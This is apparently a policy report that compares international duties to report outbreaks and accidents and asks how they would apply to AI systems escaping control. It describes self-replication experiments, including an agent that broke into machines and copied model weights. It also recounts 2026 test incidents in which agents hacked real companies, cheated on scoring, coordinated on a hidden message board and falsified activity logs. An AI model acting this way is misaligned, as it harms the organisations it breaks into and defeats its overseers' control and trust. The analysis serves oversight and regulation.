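The International Health Regulations are legally binding rules adopted by WHO's member states. For decades they required states to report only a few named diseases, which by the end of the twentieth century were cholera, plague and yellow fever. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it. China reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known case.

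SARS prompted a complete revision of the International Health Regulations in 2005. The revised version covered dangerous events whatever their cause. The regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, and Palestine joined in December 2025. Amendments adopted in 2024 took effect in September 2025 for 182 of these countries. Eleven governments had rejected the amendments, including those of the United States, Brazil and Germany. Seven of the eleven said they first needed parliamentary approval.

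A report should travel like this:

1. Local health workers who see more illness or death than expected report it upwards immediately.
2. National authorities assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
3. If the event qualifies, they notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.
4. They go on sending case numbers, laboratory results and details of what they are doing about it.

The 24 hours therefore start later than the name suggests. If a provincial hospital's report reaches the ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday, the ministry has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to assess it and until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell WHO. Any time the report spent in the province does not count. But a ministry that misses the deadline cannot argue, as it could under Article 17, that it was still finding out during three more days of checking.

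To decide whether an event qualifies, officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 called the decision instrument. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows how the latest amendments changed it. The chart sorts events into three boxes:

- Smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. The annex treats any case as unexpected and potentially serious, so a government must report even one.
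- Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, Ebola and similar haemorrhagic fevers, and diseases of regional concern such as dengue. Officials must put an outbreak of any of these through four questions.
- Anything else of potential international concern, including events with no known cause. These go through the same questions. The 2024 amendments added a specific mention of clusters of severe respiratory disease "of unknown or novel cause", which would describe the first COVID-19 patients.

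A government must notify WHO of an event if it judges that at least two of these criteria are met: the event has a serious impact on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade.

So a cluster of deaths from an unexplained pneumonia is reportable before anyone knows whether it can spread, because it is both serious and unusual. By contrast, nobody had tested the escaped maize in Mexico, and the lack of evidence gave the government a respectable argument for not reporting it. If officials know too little even to complete the flow chart, under the regulations they "should" (before 2024, "may") keep WHO informed and consult it.

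The question about travel and trade restrictions is well designed. If a ministry wants to hide an outbreak because it fears a ban on its exports, that fear is also evidence for one of the two "yes" answers that would require it to report.

An "event" also includes an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a laboratory accident can count before anyone falls ill. A modified virus that sickened people but did not harm wildlife might not trigger Article 17 of the biosafety rules, read literally, but it could well qualify as an event.

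### What WHO can do without a notification

Neither Article 17 nor the nuclear convention deals with a government that stays silent. The health regulations do. WHO may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors' mailing lists or another government, and the procedure then runs as follows:

1. WHO assesses the report and asks the state concerned to verify it.
2. The state must acknowledge the request within 24 hours and, within the same time, send what it knows.
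3. WHO offers to help assess the danger, which can include sending experts if the state agrees.
4. If the state refuses the offer, WHO "should" share what it has with other countries when the risk is great enough to justify it. This too was only a "may" before 2024.

A country that finds an infected traveller or contaminated goods from abroad must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. After taking the advice of an expert committee, WHO's Director-General can declare an international emergency even if the country where the outbreak began disagrees.

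Brazil's failed proposal in the biosafety talks would have required a suspected state of origin to investigate when a neighbour raised the alarm. WHO's power to seek verification works in much the same way, except that WHO acts as an intermediary. That probably makes it easier to use, since a small country does not have to accuse a large one directly.

The regulations also give a reporting government some confidentiality. WHO generally may not pass a notification on to other states until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found a similar reason, such as control measures that are unlikely to work. When it shares information with other governments, it does so in confidence. Under Article 17, by contrast, every warning goes straight to a public website. Confidentiality makes an early report less damaging to the government that sends it, but other countries may lose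 days of preparation.

### How the clock ran in Wuhan

COVID-19 tested nearly all of these provisions. On 27 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor in Wuhan, told the local health authorities that several patients had an unusual pneumonia. The city's health commission posted a notice about the cluster on 31 December, and WHO's office in China found it online. WHO asked the Chinese government for verification on 1 January 2020. The government replied on 3 January with details of 44 cases.

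That was two days after the request, although the regulations allow only one, and seven days after the doctor's report. This was still far better than the 87 days SARS had taken. The new rules were only part of the reason, because China had invested heavily in disease surveillance after SARS and news travels faster online than it did in 2003. But WHO did not have to wait for a notification before asking, and the old regulations would not have required China to answer.

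The 24-hour rule did much less to speed up later disclosures. A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome on 11 January, about six days after completing it and without official permission. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. The duty to keep WHO informed requires "timely" information but sets no deadline, so a government can meet the 24-hour rule and then release the most important facts slowly.

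### South Africa's reward for reporting early

South Africa's reporting of the new Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was about as good as disease reporting gets. Its laboratories found the variant in a sample taken on 9 November 2021, and the country told WHO about it 15 days after that date, on 24 November.

Within two days Britain had stopped flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours, several of which had found no cases. The European Union and the United States announced restrictions too. Dutch scientists then retested old samples and found Omicron in two of them, from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. No country closed its borders to the Netherlands on the same scale. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill at detecting new variants. South African scientists said the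 loss of flights also threatened their supply of the laboratory chemicals they needed to keep tracking the virus.

Britain took the southern African countries off its restricted list on 15 December, and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December. By then Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries.

The governments that imposed the bans had some justification. They had very little information about how dangerous Omicron was, and delaying its spread by a few days might have let them give more people booster vaccinations. The health regulations allow such measures if they are based on science and no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. A government that significantly disrupts travel must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why, but if WHO finds the explanation poor, it can only ask the government to reconsider. Several countries wanted to tighten these rules in the 2024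 negotiations, but got little more than an offer of WHO's help in arranging talks between the states involved.

Peru suffered similar losses before South Africa did. In 1991, a cholera epidemic led other countries to refuse its food and tourists to stay away, and it lost an estimated 770 million dollars. Canada suffered the same kind of harm on a smaller scale when it briefly lost wheat customers after the find in Alberta.

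It is hard to show how many reports such losses have prevented, because an outbreak that a government successfully hides leaves no record. But the losses clearly give governments an incentive to hide outbreaks, and a shorter deadline does not change that. Some benefit for the country that reports might. The 2024 amendments require WHO to help countries obtain vaccines, tests and other products during a declared emergency. They also set up a body to coordinate funding, although not the new fund that developing countries had asked for, and neither measure would have compensated South Africa for a lost tourist season.

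### States outside the special treaties

A state that has joined none of these treaties may still have to warn its neighbours of a danger it knows about. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and 45 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible, by 11 votes to 5, because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn approaching ships.

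The court's treatment of the evidence would help any state that suspected its neighbour of hiding an accident. A government controls its own territory, so outsiders can seldom get direct proof of what it knew, and the judges let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. Naval experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal lookout must have seen the minelayers, who would have needed at least two hours to lay the mines. *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented, objecting to condemning a state on circumstantial evidence.

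IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) reproduces the three principles on which the duty to warn rested: basic humanity, the freedom of ships to travel by sea, and each state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory in ways that violate other states' rights. These principles plainly cover fallout heading for a city, but they fit less well when the accident is likely to harm only a native fish.

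For biodiversity, the duty to give notice in Article 14(1)(d) of the Convention on Biological Diversity partly fills the gap. It also requires states to act to prevent or reduce the damage, and it covers areas beyond any state's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. But as a treaty duty it binds only parties to the Convention, and the United States is not a party.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) state the rule most broadly. They cover all lawful activities that risk causing significant harm across a border "through their physical consequences". The state of origin must prepare contingency plans. In an emergency, it must notify the states at risk "without delay" and by the fastest means it has. The commentary takes "without delay" to mean as soon as the state learns of the emergency.

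These articles are not binding by themselves. The UN General Assembly took note of them, and the International Law Commission's page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They matter to the extent that they describe customary law. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, argues that they now largely do, because international courts have confirmed the main principles. Pemmaraju steered the articles through the Commission and so has a stake in their success.

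The court decisions also give limited direct support for a duty to warn of emergencies. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay should have informed Argentina before authorising pulp mills on their shared river, but that duty came from a treaty between the two states. In 2015 it held that Nicaragua had no duty to notify Costa Rica about dredging a river, because the work posed no risk of significant harm. Both cases concerned planned projects. It would be odd if a state had to tell its neighbour about a proposed pulp mill but not about a fire at one, so the duty extends easily to emergencies, though the courts have mostly left others to extend it.

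A state outside the special treaties therefore very probably has a duty to warn others of a serious danger it knows is heading their way. Customary law doesn't set a deadline in hours, list what the warning must contain or name an organisation to notify. An injured state can usually sue over a breach only if both states have accepted a court's jurisdiction. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. The law is also unsettled on how far the duty covers non-physical harm. Pemmaraju thinks parts of the duty could apply to cyberattacks, but the 2001 articles were not written for them.

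### The three treaties compared

| | Cartagena Protocol, Article 17 | Nuclear notification convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may send a modified organism across a border, if significant harm is likely | An accident with an actual or likely release that may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety | Any case of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four criteria |
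| Clock | "As soon as" the Party knows | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment, with 48 hours to assess urgent reports |
| Recipient | States at risk, the Biosafety Clearing-House and, where appropriate, international organisations | States at risk and the IAEA, which informs others | WHO, which informs other states in confidence |
| Independent sources of information | None | None in the convention, though other states can detect fallout themselves | WHO can use unofficial reports and require an answer within 24 hours; other states must report cases and goods that reach them |
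| Help offered in return | None, only consultation | States may request help under the companion convention, but others may refuse | WHO must offer help with assessing the event, and supports access to health products in a declared emergency; no compensation for travel or trade bans |

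## What counts as an AI system escaping

The nuclear convention and the health regulations describe, with varying precision, the events a state must report. "AI escape" has no such definition, and its use varies widely. The TechSpot article *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) applies the term to a model that contacted an outside chatbot while still running on its developer's computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the word more sparingly. A model in one of its tests invented online identities and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes this as "not a case of a model escaping".

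A duty to report escapes would need a firmer definition. A workable one is that an AI system has escaped when it, or a copy of it, is running somewhere its developer did not authorise, and the developer cannot stop it.

### Four events that people confuse

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run commands or use the internet as well as write text.

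| Event | What happens | Is it an AI escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A person copies the file and takes it away | Only once somebody runs the stolen copy |
| Unauthorised access | A model reaches an outside system it should not, while still running where its developer allows | No |
| Self-replication onto an outside machine | A model sets up a working copy of itself on a machine its developer does not control | Yes, if the developer did not authorise the copy and cannot stop it |
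| Uncontrolled spread | Copies keep running and multiplying, and nobody can stop them | Yes |

A stolen model file does nothing while it sits on a disk, but it meets the definition of an escape once the thief runs it, even though the model did nothing to get out. The thief may still have full control of it, so an escape is not the same as a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses "loss of control" for a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. A model that stayed on its developer's own servers but defeated every attempt to shut it down would be out of control without having escaped.

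In a case of unauthorised access, the model stays where it is and sends commands, much as a human hacker can rob a bank from home. The developer can end the attack by stopping the model, but this does not undo the damage already done.

Some agents could also move without their weights. Such an agent is a fairly small program that sends each question over the internet to a model in a data centre. If the program copied itself to a stranger's computer and kept using the model from there, that would not be an escape, because the developer could cut it off by closing the account. To do that, the developer would first have to notice the copy.

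The hardest cases depend on what "can stop it" means. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server, and the cloud company will switch the server off if the developer asks. It makes sense to count this as an escape until the company acts, because the developer needs the company's help and must know whom to contact. It would become uncontrolled spread only if nobody could stop the copies.

### Why published weights are different

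Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Alibaba does with many of its Qwen models. These developers cannot stop the copies that other people run, but they have authorised them, so ordinary use of an open model is not an escape.

An open model might also break into a stranger's computer and install itself there. This arguably meets the definition, because permission to download a model does not include permission to install it on other people's machines. But the developer has no list of who is running its model and would probably not know about the break-in. Whoever started the agent would be best placed to report it, and that person may have caused it on purpose. A reporting rule that relies on the developer therefore works only for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

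### What continued copying needs

Uncontrolled spread requires more than one successful copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade, describes the full cycle, in which an agent must acquire new computing power and set up copies there, and the copies must repeat the process without human oversight.

To copy itself, an agent needs access to its weights. A model cannot normally read its own weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, but an agent that can reach the file containing them could copy it like any other. Developers of closed models guard that file, but an agent running on an open model can download it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it includes the application code and the software environment in which the model runs, as well as the weights.

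A self-copying AI needs a lot of computing power. Palisade's researchers used an open Qwen model with about 122 billion weights, which take up 244 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer the file in about 33 minutes, so its size is only a minor obstacle to copying. But running the model at that size would take at least four data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressing each weight to half a byte would shrink the file to 61 gigabytes, small enough for one such chip but still far too big for most office computers.

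Somebody has to pay for the chips, unless the agent steals access to them. If a chip rents for two dollars an hour, four cost 192 dollars a day. Money has been an obstacle for at least one model. In a test described below, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways of paying for a phone number, and all of them failed. Stolen access may be easier to get, since agents in other incidents used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online.

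Finally, the copies must keep running long enough to reproduce. Let *R* be the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before somebody switches it off. If *R* is 1.5, ten copies lead to about 76 in the fifth generation. If *R* is 0.8, the fifth generation has about three, and the line eventually dies out. Defenders can therefore eliminate the copies without catching them all at once, if they keep *R* below one. If they relax too early, a single surviving copy could start the growth again.

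Copies of a large model would leave traces, such as unusual bills and network traffic. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) asked 14 specialists how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. The paper rates the chance of spotting replication as low from public information but high for a regulator with access to cloud companies' data. An agent running entirely on its own hardware would be harder to find than one using a cloud service. The paper also argues that copying weights is becoming a less central concern than what agents do through ordinary paid access to a model, which the provider can cut off.

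### Replication in experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in December 2024 that agents built on open models from Meta and Alibaba had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 systems succeeded. The researchers had told the agents to replicate and given them access to their own files, so the experiments tested little more than whether an agent could install and start a program.

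RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in April 2025, separately measured whether models could obtain weights, computing power and money, and whether they could keep a copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each task. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Many of the tasks were simulations, and a model that passes each step separately may still fail to complete them all in sequence.

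Both sets of results are now mainly of historical interest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that in the earlier replication experiments, the agent already had access to the machine it copied itself to. In Palisade's experiments, reported in May 2026, the agent had to break in first. It then transferred its full weights and started a working copy, which broke into another machine and did the same. Palisade showed a chain of three such hops and believes it was the first to show a model completing the whole process.

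Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, were also tested. They could not copy their own weights, so each had to install the Qwen model instead. Claude succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts, and GPT-5.4 did substantially worse. This was not self-replication as defined above, because neither model copied itself, but the result is worrying. Even if a company guards its own weights perfectly, its model could still spread somebody else's.

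The 81 per cent also applies only to the first hop. The installed Qwen model would have to carry out the next break-in, and it may be a less able hacker than Claude. The researchers chose the goal and the targets, and any machine that ran the copy had to be powerful enough for it. A chain of three hops is little evidence of how often an agent would find such machines on the open internet, or how long the copies would last once the owners noticed them.

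*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, describes a test that comes closer to showing whether an agent would copy itself without being asked. Agents must keep an AI service running smoothly while an automated process periodically shrinks the service to free up resources, so making copies is a sensible way to do the job. The test is artificial in another respect, because it puts the agent in charge of the system that hosts AI models, and few agents have a job like that.

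The newest paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), examines a different method, in which a model writes out a program and training material that can be used to train a new model. The new model should then be able to write out the same program and material. Most of the experiments use tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights. The largest of these is some 100,000 times smaller than Palisade's Qwen model. Retraining a large model this way would take far more computing power than copying a file.

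Reproduction by retraining could matter later because a retrained model can differ from its parent and pass the differences on, whereas a copied file is identical to the original. It would also make an escape harder to define, since a changed descendant is not strictly a copy. A reporting rule should probably cover both exact copies and changed descendants.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their models had entered real systems during tests. The largest case began at OpenAI, which was running tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many of the exercises could not be solved in the permitted way. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, exploited previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software, and reached the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the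 servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the exercises were scored.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, without knowing by whom. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about activity inside the company's own network, and OpenAI linked it to the attack the next day. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the company could have known earlier. But the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the team's observation meant.

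The attack was unauthorised access on a large scale, not an escape. OpenAI describes no copying of model weights in its technical report. The agents left a small control program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, but it contained no model and could do little without an agent to send commands.

Two details still bear on what a real escape might look like. First, stopping a model does not always undo the access it gained. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the software service. Second, OpenAI needed time to find everything it had to switch off. It had reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but then found another version, which it stopped on 29 July. All of this happened on systems that OpenAI itself ran.

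An outside inquiry supports part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched these agents itself, so large numbers of agents can cooperate without any having copied themselves. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. They did not examine how far the break-in went, or anything that happened after 13 July. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the activity records reviewed. These falsifications were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. The evidence that no copying took place is good but not conclusive.

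OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

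In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Anthropic reported that Claude had not copied itself out in any of the three incidents, so all of them count as unauthorised access. A fourth incident, from January, also counts as unauthorised access. The first search had missed it. Anthropic found it in August, then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth incident in September.

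In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the open connection. By September it also blamed the models for being reckless and too ready to explain away signs that the internet was real. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer hints that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The first account of an AI incident may be partly wrong about the cause, even if it is quick and honest.

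Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has said one of its models also hacked a real system in a test before release. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Although the headline calls this a "breakout", entering another company's systems is unauthorised access, and it counts as an escape only if the model also sets up a copy there.

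AISI deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access, to see what models could do with the tools a human attacker would have. It had also switched off some of the models' safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. One agent had left accounts and instructions that later agents used, but AISI reports no agent that tried to break out of the test environment or copy itself. The incident was also a case of unauthorised access, because the agents were allowed to use the internet but not to attack people there.

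On 20 September, an OpenAI research model working on a question in an environment with restricted internet access found a gap in the filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot called this an escape. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. TechSpot mentions no copying. The model was still where OpenAI had put it, and OpenAI could stop it, though slowly, so this was another case of unauthorised access.

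OpenAI has since further isolated its training environments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, which gave engineers a chance to close them.

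The table gives the dates for the cases in which the timing is reasonably clear.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester noticed | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 July (internet), 11 July (break-in) | 19 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude, first three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Claude, fourth case | January | August | By September | September |
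| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| OpenAI model that contacted a chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | None identified | 25 September |

In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three cases, the developer told those affected within about three days of finding out. Most of the delay came earlier, when nobody had noticed or understood what was happening. A 24-hour deadline that started only when the company knew would have shortened the delay by a few days at most.

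A further case may not fit that pattern. In June, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health insurance statistics. The Australian authorities heard about it only in September, TechSpot reports. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. This was again unauthorised access, but by an American company's model to a foreign government's system.

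## Who must be told of an AI escape

No law written for AI required the United States to tell Australia about the OpenAI agent on its health statistics website. As of December 2026, the main AI incident laws require companies to report to regulators, but none requires a government to warn another country's government.

Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is new. In July 2025 only China and the European Union required it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting law that September, and New York's governor signed one in December that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

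### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, a deadline no more precise than the Cartagena Protocol's "as soon as".

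An incident is serious, in the definition that DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four kinds of incident that must be reported under the Act involve harm that has already happened. If a model copied itself to a rented server in Poland and did nothing else there, its developer would probably have nothing to report. Under the biosafety rule, the duty begins earlier, and a government must warn its neighbours once harm is likely.

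A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. It adds deadlines, which run from the moment a company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
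| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day category fits an AI escape well because it is defined by the event rather than the damage. But the Code uses the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a company could argue that the five-day deadline applies only if the breach has also caused one of the four harms. The more natural reading is that copying the weights is enough, because a developer will rarely know within five days what a copy has done elsewhere. Nobody has tested this reading, though, and the Code applies only to companies that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, but Meta declined to in 2025.

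The Code also deals with near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found them in three of the Code's measures. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework, but not to tell the AI Office. To make reporting less daunting, the Code provides that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Separate rules in Article 73 cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the reporting deadlines start once the provider knows of a possible serious incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. These rules would seldom apply to an agent that escaped from a laboratory, because it would seldom count as high-risk.

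### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require one for future incidents.

In another case, independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, September 2026). OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit a security flaw.

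Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it, but Euractiv reported ten days later that OpenAI had not. Euractiv's version is more likely, because Euractiv was in direct contact with the Commission and Hennis may have mistaken remarks about the Hugging Face report for remarks about the wiki.

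If so, OpenAI formally reported only the most serious of the three incidents. As Euractiv suggests, that is consistent with a narrow reading of "serious incident", and the Act's wording makes such a reading hard to fault. Under that reading, the AI Office would learn about less serious incidents from outside researchers or the press.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

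The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. (The law's section on whistleblowers also counts damage to property.)
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.
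3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only the fourth kind applies without confirmed harm. So if one model falsifies its activity log to copy itself abroad, and another copies itself through a connection that somebody left open, the developer might have to report the first case within 15 days but would not have to report the second, though both copies are equally hard to switch off.

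California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI criticises the European rules for not requiring an independent investigation after a report.

New York nearly adopted a much broader rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, listed the "escape of the model weights" among its safety incidents. An escape counted if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments largely replaced its definitions with California's, so the final version mostly requires actual harm.

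New York did keep a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| | Applies | Deadline | Recipient | Must a company report an escape without confirmed harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Probably not |
| EU Code of Practice | To signatories | 5 days for copied weights | AI Office | Probably, if the weights were copied |
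| California, SB 53 | Yes | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if there is imminent danger | Only if the model deceived its developer and catastrophic risk rose |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California |

All these rules rely on the developer to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a memo responding to New York's regulation, calls for independent reporting on open models and agents too. It cites a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A rule that relies on developers would probably miss such a worm.

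### Whether the European duties reach testing

Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models. The AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have therefore argued that the summer's incidents lie outside the Act.

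There are three main replies.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that unnamed people familiar with the Commission's thinking suggest the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 offers some support for this, since it requires companies to assess and reduce risks that may stem from the "development" of their most powerful models, as well as from their sale and use.

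Companies also keep testing models after releasing them. The exclusion covers activity "prior to" a model's release, so it is a weak defence when a company is testing a model that customers can already buy.

Finally, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might seem to include an agent inside another company's servers. This is the least convincing reply, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, and not for an agent's accidental escape from a test.

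The answer probably depends on whether the model was already on the market. If so, the companies have little protection. Otherwise, the wording favours them, and the Commission would need to persuade a court that "development" in Article 55 overrides a general exclusion. Exempting unreleased models would leave a serious gap, because a company's newest model is often its most capable and the one it understands least.

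Assessing risks and reporting incidents are separate duties under the Act, and the theory that Stanciuc describes concerns assessing risks. The Commission could therefore win a case about poor risk assessment without settling whether a company must report an escape from a test.

California's law avoids much of this problem. It has no general exclusion for testing, and it requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

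### The Commission's steps against OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its procedure for evaluating models and imposing fines took effect on 10 August, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records. Since then the Commission has moved in stages:

- **24 August:** The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
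- **9 October:** The European Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists on incidents in which companies had lost control of models.
- **14 October:** News emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents, in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already sent documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient, Constantin adds.
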